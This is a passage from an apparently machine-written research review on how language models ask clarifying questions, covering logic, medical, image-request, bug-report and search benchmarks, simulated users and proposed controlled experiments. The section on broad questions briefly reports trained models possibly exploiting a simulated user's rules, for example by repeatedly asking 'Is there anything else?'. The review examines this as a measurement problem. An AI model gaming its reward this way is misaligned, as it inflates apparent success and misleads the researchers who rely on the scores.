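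The reasoning that models wrote before their first question fits this pattern. Models that planned to ask about the necessary facts were more likely to succeed, while general remarks that more information was needed were unrelated to success.

### Stopping before the answer is settled

The table shows results for logic problems with three missing facts. The fourth column is calculated from the second, on the assumption that a model always answers correctly when it has enough information and guesses right half the time otherwise.

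| Model | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Expected if it guessed the rest | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.3% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 3.7 |

The calculation comes within four points of the actual accuracy for 12 of the 15 models tested, including these five. Lucky guesses therefore hide much of the difference in how well the models ask questions. GPT-5 leads Qwen3-30B by 68 points in sufficiency but by only 36 in accuracy. Qwen3-30B solved 97.6% of these problems when it received all the missing facts, so poor reasoning is not the main explanation for its failures.

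Gemini-3-Flash asked fewer than three questions on average, so it must often have stopped too early. The gene problems give clearer evidence of stopping too early. In most of those that ask the model to predict the state of one marker gene, there are ten or fewer genes to ask about and the model has ten turns, so it could usually succeed by asking about every gene. When four values were missing, GPT-5 asked only 2.9 questions on average and had enough information in 51.5% of these problems, although it answered 79% correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro asked 3.9 questions and had enough information in 90.5%. But it had enough in only 38% of the logic problems with three missing facts, so doing well in one subject does not guarantee doing well in another.

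In a harder version of the maths task, Qwen3-30B answered more than half of the problems that lacked one number without asking anything, while GPT-5-mini always asked for what it needed. The maths prompt left the model to decide whether it had enough information, whereas the logic prompt warned that the initial facts were insufficient. Removing that warning lowered the small Qwen3-4B's sufficiency by 14 points but had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini.

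To test whether early stopping caused failures, Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer until the model had asked three questions. Qwen3-30B's sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 56.0% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini and a version of gpt-oss-20B showed no significant change. The Qwen models also asked more questions than the rule required, perhaps because a rejection indicated that something was still missing. So stopping too early was a large part of the problem for some models.

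GPT-5 had the opposite tendency in logic. In 81.5% of its conversations at k = 3, it kept asking questions after the answer was settled. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing about the target from such questions. GPT-5 may not yet have worked out that it had enough information, or it may have been checking its reasoning. The experiment did not penalize questions, so it does not show whether GPT-5 would have stopped sooner with a penalty.

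### The order of questions in clinical pathways

For the medical problems, Huang and colleagues used 59 diagnostic decision trees from textbooks and guidelines. In the tree for pelvic pain, whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. The team hid the last few findings on a path through a tree, and the model had to ask for them and choose the right recommendation.

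Models that obtained every necessary finding were generally more accurate if they had asked in the order of the tree. In a regression, obtaining the findings was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and asking in that order was usually the second strongest.

Under Bayes' rule, the same findings should lead to the same belief in any order. The models may use findings less well when they arrive in an unnatural order. Alternatively, a model that knows little about pelvic pain may both ask in an odd order and choose the wrong treatment. To address this second possibility, the team gave models all 59 trees. Accuracy rose but remained well short of perfect, and the effect of order persisted. This makes lack of medical knowledge a less likely explanation, although a model that follows the wrong tree would still make both mistakes. Giving the same model the same findings in different orders would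 test the effect of order directly.

### Different models reading the same transcript

In 20 Questions, the model writes its own questions. After each game, Huang and colleagues scored the quality of each question by the fraction of the remaining uncertainty it was expected to remove, given a pool of possible targets. A person who compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing the scores agreed with them in 76.5% of cases.

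Models that asked similarly informative questions had very different success rates. On common animals, places, foods and objects, Gemini-3-Flash's questions removed an expected 17.7% of the uncertainty per turn and Qwen3-30B's removed 16.7%, but Gemini identified 47.8% of the targets and Qwen identified 27.9%. The gap was almost as large when a different model answered the questions.

These models played separate games, so small differences between their questions could add up. The team therefore ran a transcript-transfer test, in which different models had to name the target from the same finished dialogues. Stronger models succeeded more often, and better questions cannot explain the difference because the questions and answers were the same for every model. This agrees with the Battleship results, where models received useful answers and then fired at the wrong squares.

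The test still does not separate using the answers from guessing. At the end of a typical game, the answers left as much uncertainty as a choice among a few equally likely objects. A stronger model may have drawn better conclusions from the transcript, or it may have better guessed which of the remaining objects someone would choose for a game. Using only transcripts that leave a single possible object would rule out the second possibility.

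### Recovering details removed from an image request

A user's request for an image is closer to ordinary assistance, because the missing information is about what the user wants. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about such requests. They present the problem in terms of the value of information, but the training never calculates that value for an individual question.

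They started with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into 20 to 45 separate details, and the team hid between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important ones more often. The language model then rewrote the rest as a short request. One request asked for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole but left out the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they face and the blue sky. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description of the image. A judge, also a language model, checks which hidden details appear in it. The reward is

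R = number of hidden details recovered / number of hidden details

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. If the assistant could guess a detail from the request alone, most attempts would include it, so including it would raise an attempt's reward only slightly above the average.

The team tested the models on 78 new images. In one condition they could not ask anything, and in another they asked exactly one question per hidden detail. "Patient" simulated users answer every question, while "impatient" ones may stop at any point. These are the shares of hidden details recovered, all with a patient user in the test:

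| Condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

The improvement from training with patient users must come from the content of the exchanges or from what the model did with the answers. The training did not improve guessing. More questions can't explain the improvement either, because every model asked the same number in the second condition.

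The experiment does not show whether the gain comes from asking better questions or from using the answers better. The same model asks the questions and writes the description, and training rewards both. The untrained model might ask reasonable questions and then leave some of the answers out of its description. A transcript-transfer test would also help here. If the trained model wrote descriptions from the untrained model's conversations, any gain over the untrained model's own descriptions would come from using the answers better.

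Weighting all details equally also makes this a narrow test of the value of information, because the reward does not teach a model that the horse and buggy matter more than the direction they face. The team repeated the scoring with importance weights and found almost identical results. But a language model had assigned those weights by reading the description, so they could not reflect what a particular user needed the image for.

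#### Deciding when to stop

In a third condition, the models decided when to stop, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail. With patient users, the patient-trained model asked about 6.7 questions per image instead of 8.6, and the impatient-trained model asked 3.8. Across both models and both kinds of user, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than with a fixed number of questions. The reward did not penalize questions, so stopping early brought no benefit. But the models had always trained with a fixed number of questions, so they had no practice in deciding when to stop.

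Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training with impatient users might teach a model to ask its most valuable questions first, but they found no clear sign of this. When tested with impatient users, who answered at most a fixed number of questions, the impatient-trained model recovered 65.9% of the details and the patient-trained model recovered 69.1%. Every detail was worth the same, so a model had little reason to ask about one before another, except that some questions are more likely to get a useful answer.

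### Broad questions and long answers

The simulated user had instructions to give one detail at a time, volunteer nothing and answer open-ended questions with "Ask me about one specific thing." The team had a language model audit 667 answers for each trained model to check whether the models had found a way around these rules.

| Audit result | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
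|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in an answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of answers that gave away more than one | 31% | 20% |
| Details the question asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Details the question asked for only by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Details the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |

Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply exploit the simulated user, because it almost never volunteered information on an unrelated subject. The audit rules out the crudest form of exploitation, the repeated "Is there anything else?" that Deng and colleagues encountered. However, most questions named only a topic, such as the background, and left the user to choose what to mention. Nearly a third of the answers to the patient-trained model contained several hidden details, despite the one-detail rule. The team did not audit the untrained model, so we don't know how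 much of the improvement came from answers that broke this rule. The auditor was the same language model that had played the user.

Exchanges became longer after training. With a fixed number of questions, each question grew by 22 to 37 words and each answer by 7 to 10. When the team adjusted for the number of questions and the length of questions, answers and descriptions, the patient-trained model's advantage with patient users fell from about 51 points to 28. When the models could choose when to stop, the adjustment reduced the advantages from 45–58 points to 6–17. The smallest remaining advantage, for the impatient-trained model with impatient users, was no longer statistically significant.

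Length therefore statistically accounts for much of the improvement, but this does not make all of it an artefact. Good questions produce informative answers, which are often longer, so adjusting for answer length can remove part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure. The improvement that remains after the adjustment is some evidence that the trained models also get more information from the same number of words. A stronger test would limit the length of questions and answers during the conversation.

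### The trial with people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered trial with 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image as close to it as possible, and answered up to 15 questions. They could stop at any point. The assistant then wrote a description, and an image generator produced one picture from it. Everyone completed six sessions, three with the untrained model and three with the patient-trained one, in random order. The team relaxed a preregistered exclusion rule based on session time, which affected three participants.

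Participants chose which details to leave out, so the team had no list of hidden details to check. Instead, the team scored how similar the participant's first request and an image made from it were to the original, then measured how much closer the final description and image came. A score of 1 means identical.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between descriptions | 0.018 | 0.035 |
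| Gain in similarity between images | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained model produced significantly larger gains on both measures. This is better evidence than any simulated test that the training helps people, because participants wrote their own requests and did not have to follow the simulator's rules. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions, but each answer was about 17 words longer. Sessions were shorter because there were fewer questions, and there was no measurable difference in time when the number of questions was equal.

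Adjusting for the number of questions and the image roughly doubled the trained model's estimated advantage, from 0.017 to 0.034 for descriptions and from 0.007 to 0.014 for images. The adjusted figures need some caution because participants decided how many questions to answer after seeing what the assistant asked. Someone who answers three long questions may differ from someone who answers three short ones, or may be dealing with an easier picture. The trained model also did better in the unadjusted comparison, which keeps the benefit of random assignment.

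Again, better guessing seems an unlikely explanation, because the trained model had no significant advantage when participants answered no questions or only one, but did when they answered three to five. Unlike the analysis of simulated users, the analysis of the human results does not adjust for answer length, so the gains might come largely from prompting people to write more about the photograph.

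The trial also did not measure whether participants were more satisfied or found the images more alike. They may have stopped earlier because they had said enough, or because the longer questions were tiring. They could look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone who asks for a new image may not yet know what they want.

### How a model could succeed without calculating information gain

A model could do well on the logic problems by finding a rule that would prove the target statement, asking about each condition whose truth it doesn't know, and trying another rule if that one fails. Some of the written reasoning follows this pattern. To find out whether a character, Alice, was "smart", Qwen3-30B looked for a rule with that conclusion, found that anyone plain and proud is smart, and asked whether she was proud. It did not compare how much it would learn from different answers. This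 procedure would also explain why models recover from a poor first question and why they cannot name the whole set in advance.

A similarly simple habit could explain much of the image results. In the human trial, the trained model more often asked what to include in the background, the foreground or the scene, while the untrained model more often asked yes-or-no questions or questions about one property, such as the colour of some lanterns. An assistant could ask about the background, foreground and scene of almost any picture without estimating which details are missing. Its questions might still have high information gain, as "Is there anything else?" did with a helpful user.

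The scores in 20 Questions also show that some questions were informative but not how the model chose them. Huang and colleagues calculated the scores after each game, using a pool of candidates that the model never saw. To test whether the image assistant tracks what is missing, researchers could keep the picture the same and change which details the request leaves out. If the request already described the background fully, an assistant with a fixed routine would still ask about it, while one that tracks the gaps would ask about something else. Researchers could then give a second model exactly the answers that the first one chose to collect. This yoked control would show how much the choice of questions contributes beyond the information itself.

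## Simpler explanations, and the experiments that would separate them

An assistant that asks questions often does better than one that doesn't, but this does not show that it chose its questions well, because any answer brings in new facts. A longer conversation also gives the model more text to work with, a simulated user may reveal too much, and people may like being consulted. Most of the comparisons described so far changed several of these factors at once.

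### Five rival explanations

Each explanation below makes at least one prediction that differs from those of the uncertainty-reduction account.

| Rival explanation | Differing prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Any added information helps, whoever chose it | Random facts help as much as the facts the model asked for | Give the model the same number of true facts, picked at random |
| More turns and tokens give the model more computation | The gain remains when the answers carry no information | Withhold the answers, or let the model spend the same tokens on reasoning |
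| The simulated user gives the answer away | Vague questions do as well as specific ones, and the gain shrinks with real people | Replace the questions with a generic invitation to say more; repeat the test with people |
| The model follows a learned checklist for the type of task | Its questions stay the same when the odds or the stakes change | Change the odds in the prompt; reuse questions from another conversation |
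| People rate an assistant higher for asking at all | Ratings rise even when the answer cannot affect the result | Discard the answers; have judges rate the result without seeing the conversation |

Every true fact about what a user wants rules out some wrong responses, so a model could improve even if it chose its questions at random. In some tasks, random choice works as well as calculation. In the eight-flight example, the questions about time, ticket and bag gain 1 bit each, so their order doesn't matter. Researchers can test whether random questions explain the improvement only in tasks where some questions gain much more information than others.

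The extreme version, in which asking any question helps, already looks wrong. When Li and colleagues evaluated CIGAsk, they also tested a method that made Qwen2.5-7B ask a clarifying question from a fixed template before every answer. This method scored lower than answering at once on questions about financial tables (0.177 against 0.312) and text passages (0.228 against 0.320). It scored slightly higher only on a third set, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous (0.076 against 0.058). Some of the difference may be due to format, because the scores on the first two sets measure word overlap with the correct answer. A version of the model fine-tuned on example conversations scored 0.581 on the financial tables without asking anything.

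Li and colleagues also trained two versions of a 3B model, only one of them with the information-gain reward. Both versions asked questions about equally often, but when the version without the reward asked a question, its final answers scored close to zero. The number of questions therefore cannot explain the difference between them.

Extra computation is a plausible explanation because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it does more when it generates more tokens. In preliminary tests by Baan and colleagues, letting Qwen3 reason before it answered factual questions took seven times as many tokens and added only 2 points of accuracy. The benefit might be larger in tasks that require calculation, so each task needs its own control for extra computation.

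In Baan and colleagues' main result, showing models ten of their own answers before each reply raised accuracy by 18.5 points on average, with the best prompt for each model. But accuracy covered only the questions a model did not decline to answer. For the Qwen3 models, most of the increase came from declining questions they would probably have got wrong, rather than from clarification.

Ratings of an assistant's questions can improve without any change in the result. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to question users about professional writing tasks. Human annotators favoured its questions by 42% and the final outlines by 28%. The outlines did improve, but judging the assistant by how much people liked its questions would have overestimated the benefit.

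### Yoked controls in research on people

Psychologists use yoked controls to separate the effect of information from the effect of choosing it. One learner chooses what to observe, and another receives the same observations in the same order. If only the information matters, the two should learn equally well.

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) used this method in a task where people learn to sort objects into two categories. *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) repeated it with drawings of television antennas that varied in size and angle. Participants had to learn which of two channels each antenna received. Active learners designed an antenna and then saw its channel. Passive learners saw randomly generated antennas, and yoked learners saw the antennas that an active learner had designed.

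In the original experiment, active learners did better than passive ones when the category depended on one feature, such as size. Yoked learners, who saw the same antennas as the active learners, did no better than passive ones. When the category depended on size and angle together, active learning gave no advantage. MacDonald and Frank also found that yoked learners did worse than active ones, but their active learners had an advantage with both kinds of category.

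Markant and Gureckis attribute the result to what they call a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. People choose observations that test their own current hypothesis, and these may be useless to someone with a different one. For example, an active learner who thinks size matters and suspects the boundary is at size 300 might test antennas of sizes 290 and 310. A yoked learner who thinks angle matters sees two antennas of almost the same size and learns little about their own hypothesis.

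The obvious alternative is that people who make choices pay more attention. In an earlier paper, *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis themselves attributed the advantage to greater engagement, which they assumed led people to consider more hypotheses. Engagement should help with both kinds of category, whereas the sampling bias should help most when people's hypotheses have the right form. The original results therefore fit the sampling bias better, but the replication is more compatible with engagement than the original results were.

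Another way to separate the two is to show people a replay of their own choices. In *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, participants made decisions from streams of samples, sometimes with some control over the sampling and sometimes while watching a recording. Half of them watched their own earlier sequences, which none reported noticing, and the other half watched someone else's. The two halves did not differ significantly in accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from being in control rather than from seeing samples that suited one's own hypotheses. However, those who saw their own sequences watched them after the active task, while the others watched before it, so practice may have hidden a difference.

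MacDonald and Frank also found that people improved more when they observed random examples before designing their own than when they did the reverse. Those who started with random examples chose more informative antennas, closer to the boundary between the categories. This fits the probabilistic account, in which a learner with a poor starting belief has little basis for choosing a good question.

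### Language-model studies that come close

A yoked person gets the active learner's observations but not their thoughts. But if a copy of the same language model receives the whole transcript, including any written reasoning, it has the same input as the original and therefore the same probabilities for its replies. The comparison can be informative only if the experimenter removes the reasoning or gives the transcript to a different model.

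Using two models in both roles would also allow for the possibility that one is simply more capable. Each model questions the same users, and each then answers from both sets of transcripts. With invented success rates, the results might be:

| | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A asked the questions | 75% | 66% |
| Model B asked the questions | 65% | 70% |

The models average 72.5% with their own questions and 65.5% with each other's. This 7-point difference would be evidence that each model's questions suit its own hypotheses. If the questions differed only in overall quality, both models would do better with the same set.

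No published study seems to do all of this for questions in conversation, but several do part of it. The closest is *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A model receives the research problem of a published machine-learning paper and tries to guess the paper's main idea by asking yes-or-no questions. A second model, which has the full text, answers them. A panel of three models scores the guesses from 1 to 10. In one experiment with 200 papers, four models each proposed a question at every turn, and one model chose which to ask. The table gives the scores after 30 questions.

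| Source of GPT-OSS-120B's questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own proposal | 4.16 |
| Its choice among four of its own proposals | 4.57 |
| A random choice among proposals from four models | 4.43 |
| Its choice among proposals from four models | 5.20 |

Every row has 30 answers, so the number of turns cannot explain the differences. Choosing from the shared pool scored 0.77 higher than picking from it at random, and the random version was not significantly better than GPT-OSS-120B alone. Having the model write four proposals itself used extra computation but gave less than half the gain of the shared pool. These results are good evidence that the choice of question matters, even among questions that language models proposed.

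GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored about 5.8 with its own questions but only 5.19 when it chose from the pool, even though the pool always included its own proposal. It may do better when it follows one line of inquiry, as hypothesis-dependent sampling would suggest, or it may sometimes choose a worse question from another model. Replaying its solo transcripts to the other three models would help distinguish these explanations.

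Huang, Chen and colleagues used the same model to write every document and varied the model that asked the questions. GPT-4o wrote each document after up to five questions to a simulated user, and a judge model scored the share of hidden requirements that the document met. GPT-4o's documents scored 0.51 with its own questions, 0.50 with questions from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.65 with questions from the trained version of that small model. So GPT-4o could use better information than its own questions obtained. In technology tasks, its documents scored lower with questions from a fine-tuned copy of itself (0.36) than with no questions (0.41), which is further evidence that extra exchanges do not always help.

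The training reward in that study was 1 whenever the simulated user needed any hidden sentence to answer the question, and 0 otherwise, so a broad question could earn the reward as easily as a precise one. The experiment therefore shows that the trained model obtained more useful material, but not how much of that came from identifying what was missing.

A model can also do better with another model's history than with its own. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports this for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did better on physics problems when it continued from the history of Qwen3.5-4B, a weaker model. The improvement was concentrated in cases where DeepSeek's own history contained a cut-off session. An experimenter who swaps transcripts therefore has to check for cut-off messages and similar faults, or the comparison may measure their effect instead of the effect of the questions.

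The most complete yoked experiment with language models concerns rewards rather than questions. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game with two button presses. One copy usually received a reward when it pressed a particular sequence. The other received the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it pressed. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on its own actions later learned a new task faster, with an average advantage of 4 percentage points of expected reward.

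Identical copies avoid an old problem with yoked animals, whose individual differences can bias the comparison. Schulz also included copies that received no rewards in the game. These copies later learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so most of the difference was a benefit of control rather than harm from lacking it. In a second experiment, both twins trained on the same prewritten actions, and the copy whose rewards matched the actions still learned faster. But the yoked twin's rewards carried no information about its actions, whereas a yoked reader of questions and answers receives accurate information. Schulz's results therefore don't show that choosing one's own questions helps.

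### More questions or better questions

If information of any kind helps, a model that asks more questions should usually do better. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this with reports of software bugs. They removed details from the reports and let a model ask a simulated user questions about them in a single message. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. As the number of questions rose, the agent's success rate levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions.

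Models may ask more questions about bugs that are harder to fix, so this pattern alone does not show that additional questions are useless. Comparing different question-writers on the same 250 reports is more informative. One of them, CLARITI, was trained with rewards for asking about useful details that the user could supply.

| Question-writer | Questions per report | Share the user could answer | Bugs fixed |
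|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the reward for useful details | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
| None, with the complete report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked almost the same number of questions, but the share of bugs the agent fixed was 6 percentage points higher with GPT-5's questions. CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by 1.2 points, which is only three bugs, so CLARITI's advantage is that it asked two fewer questions per report.

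The last two versions of CLARITI are harder to explain. Both asked about 0.85 answerable questions per report (the number of questions times the share with answers). Yet the agent fixed 19 more bugs with one than with the other, and the version with fewer fixes scored slightly higher on the team's measure of relevance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context. That may be true, but both versions also asked fewer questions than the full model, and a gap of this size is only about twice its standard error. The two measures evidently don't cover everything that makes a question useful.

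Search tasks show a similar share of wasted questions. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed details such as the time or place from 518 queries based on real Baidu searches. A model asked one to three questions, and a simulated user answered only from the complete query, replying "unknown" if the query didn't contain the answer. In a separate step, the model that played the user rewrote the shortened query, seeing only that query and the questions and answers, and a search system ran the result. The score is the percentage of important facts that the search recovered, weighted by importance.

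With one question, between 60% and 70% of the replies were "unknown", depending on the model. Questions about region alone failed 75% to 87% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro asked about location in half of its conversations and Kimi-K2 in 14%. This seems to be a stock question that models ask because it sounds sensible for almost any search.

| Questions allowed | GPT-5.2: no usable answer | GPT-5.2: score | ERNIE-4.5: no usable answer | ERNIE-4.5: score |
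|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 19.4 | – | 19.4 |
| 1 | 62% | 26.5 | 68% | 23.5 |
| 2 | 38% | 27.1 | 50% | 26.4 |
| 3 | 19% | 26.3 | 39% | 28.3 |

Huang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is obtaining information, but the results for GPT-5.2 do not fit this conclusion well. It obtained, on average, more than three times as many usable answers with three questions as with one, but its score did not improve. ERNIE-4.5 obtained fewer usable answers but scored higher. ERNIE-4.5 also simulated the user, rewrote the query and judged the results in every condition, so its questions may have suited the rest of the system, which could explain its higher score.

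The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model rewrites the query without any dialogue. Gemini's single question drew the most "unknown" replies, yet its score rose by 6.4 points, twice the increase for Qwen3-235B. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the rewriting, or from topics mentioned in the question. The measured benefit also depends on the judge. One question from GPT-5.2 raised the score by 7 points when ERNIE was the judge, but by only about 2 when GPT or Claude was.

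In both the software and the search study, a question counted as unanswerable if the original text didn't contain the answer. But people know more than they write, so someone who searches for a good dentist can say which city they live in even if they left it out of the query. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often people would be unable to answer, though most users indeed couldn't answer a question about software internals.

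### How simulated users differ from people

A user simulator can be too helpful as well as too ignorant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 τ-Bench tasks, the customer-service problems that Deng and colleagues used to test their clarifier. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a more uniform style than people and showed too little frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, which matters for any study that measures success by their ratings. Generally more capable models did not necessarily make more realistic simulators.

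Simulators do not seem to raise every agent's score by the same amount, so comparisons between agents may not be valid. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a study of the τ-Bench retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, and they exposed different kinds of failure than human users did. A question-asking method that scores higher than another in simulation could therefore score lower with people.

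Some errors are failures to follow instructions. *MultiVerse* (2026) cites an audit from τ²-bench that found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulator inherited from τ-Bench. The rate was 16% in τ²-bench's new telecom tasks, which restricted what the user could do. Even 16% is large compared with many of the gains from better questions, such as the 3.4 points from Deng and colleagues' clarifier.

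Simulators may also use knowledge that the person they represent would not have. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes a test in which a model plays someone who knows little about a subject and rates an obscure real item and an invented one with a similar name, such as "psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb". If the person could not tell real from invented, the model's ratings should not differ systematically. Experimenters could run a similar test in customer service by changing a database entry that the customer cannot see and checking whether the simulated customer's messages change.

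Stricter rules prevent some of these leaks. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a simulated user that reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches that detail in meaning, and deflects other questions without giving hints. Each detail leaves the hidden list once revealed. Open questions are useless with this simulated user, as they are with Deng and colleagues' strict simulator. Researchers could test each method with both a strict and a helpful simulator, report whether the ranking of methods changes, and then check the result with people.

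### A checklist may be a stored solution

The checklist explanation seems to fit some of the best results. CLARITI's training gave fixed weights to six kinds of detail, from 0.34 for error messages to 0.065 for external references. For one PDF formatting bug, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example and the software versions. Many bug-report forms ask for similar details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that CLARITI mentioned the visible symptom and the affected component, and they had penalised the model for asking similar questions about different bugs. But a model could fit each bug's details into a standard list without estimating what the particular user had left out.

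A defender of the account can reply that a good checklist solves the same problem in advance, because its questions are ones whose answers tended to be informative and useful across many earlier requests. CLARITI's weights, for example, were calculated before the conversation, from an analysis of which details were associated with successful fixes. When a new request resembles the earlier ones, the checklist and a fresh calculation will produce nearly the same questions. Good performance on ordinary requests therefore doesn't show which method a system is using.

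As in the flight example, they differ when the odds change. Suppose an assistant at a company help desk handles login failures with three possible causes: an expired password, a locked account and a network outage. It can ask whether the error message mentions an expired password, or whether colleagues can log in, which reveals whether there is an outage. Both answers are reliable. Expired passwords and locked accounts are equally common, and the prompt gives the share of today's failures caused by an outage.

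| Share due to an outage | Gain from asking about the message | Gain from asking about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.17 bits | 0.29 bits |

An assistant that weighs these odds should ask about the message in the first case and about colleagues in the second. In the third, it should probably ask nothing and tell the user about the outage, unless a wrong guess would be serious. A fixed checklist would produce the same first question in all three cases. A model that asks about whatever the prompt emphasises might ask about colleagues every time, because all three prompts mention an outage. The prompts differ only in the number, so their wording cannot explain a change in the assistant's response.

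A model might also have learned a general rule for adjusting its questions to stated odds, in which case it makes little difference to the user whether we call the rule stored or calculated. Learning from recorded examples does not necessarily limit a model to a fixed list of questions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that agents trained only on recorded behaviour can learn to experiment first and then pursue a goal, and can apply this strategy to new causal structures if they can experiment during the test. Language models did so after a few examples with explanations. The relevant evidence is whether a model's questions change appropriately in new conditions, however it learned to ask them.

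### An experiment that separates the explanations

The decisive experiment would use the same model to write the final response in every condition. Each task would have a hidden intent drawn from a known probability distribution. All conditions would have the same token budget, and those with dialogue would have the same number of turns. Without dialogue, the model could spend the whole budget on reasoning. Some questions would need to be much more informative than others, and people should answer the questions in at least part of the experiment. The success rates below are invented.

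| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No dialogue | 40% |
| The model's own questions, with answers withheld | 42% |
| Random relevant questions | 55% |
| A generic invitation to say more | 60% |
| Questions the model asked a different user | 68% |
| Another model's questions for this user | 73% |
| The model's own questions | 75% |
| The model's own questions, with another user's answers | 25% |

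Success rises from 40% without dialogue to 55% with random questions, and to 75% when the model chooses the questions. When the user's answers are withheld, success rises by 2 points over no dialogue. So about 2 of the 15 points gained with random questions may come from the extra turns or from the model thinking about its own questions, and the rest from the information in the answers.

A checklist could explain 13 of the 20 points, because questions that the model asked a different user score 13 points above random questions. Fitting the questions to the present user adds the remaining 7. The other model's questions do almost as well as the model's own. In this example, a good question would help regardless of which model asked it, so there would be little sign of the hypothesis-dependent advantage found in people.

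The 15 and 20 points also depend on the pool of random questions. If the pool contained many silly ones, random questions would do worse and selection would appear more important. Selection could also help only because the chosen questions are easier to answer. To check this, the experimenters could count the facts the model obtains with its own questions and give another copy of the model the same number of true facts, picked at random. If that copy also reached 75%, the benefit of selection would come from obtaining more facts rather than more relevant ones.

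*RECALL* (2026) made a comparison of this kind by adding demonstrations to the training data of a model that controls a robot. The success rate was 59.8% before the additions, 60.2% after adding ordinary demonstrations, and 72.4% after adding a matched amount of data from situations where the model was uncertain. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the choice of data. However, the demonstrations from uncertain situations also showed the robot how to recover from difficulties, which may explain the gain. Training the model on demonstrations from difficult situations picked without regard to uncertainty would show whether the uncertainty measure was necessary.

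A model that uses the answers it receives should do worse with another user's answers than with none, because it will produce what the other user wanted. If its success rate stayed at 75%, the answers could not be responsible for the gain. The researchers would then repeat the main conditions, varying the odds, the stakes and the burden of each question. The model's first question should change when the odds or the stakes favour a different detail, and as questions become more burdensome, the model should drop the least valuable ones first.

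Several outcomes would count against the account. If random questions did as well as chosen ones in a task where questions differ greatly in expected value, choosing by information gain or value of information would have no practical benefit there. If the model's questions succeeded but never changed with the odds, stakes or costs, it would be wrong to describe the model as an uncertainty reducer, though engineers could still use the calculation to write a good checklist. If the model's questions did only as well as a generic invitation to say more, that would be less damaging, because an open question is informative when users are forthcoming. The tie would count against the account if it persisted with users who volunteer nothing.

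The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 90 separate conversations in each condition. Detecting the difference between 68% and 75%, which separates a checklist from questions fitted to the user, would take about 650 per condition. Using the same requests in every condition would reduce these numbers, but a test with 50 or 100 tasks could easily miss the smaller difference, which matters most for the description.
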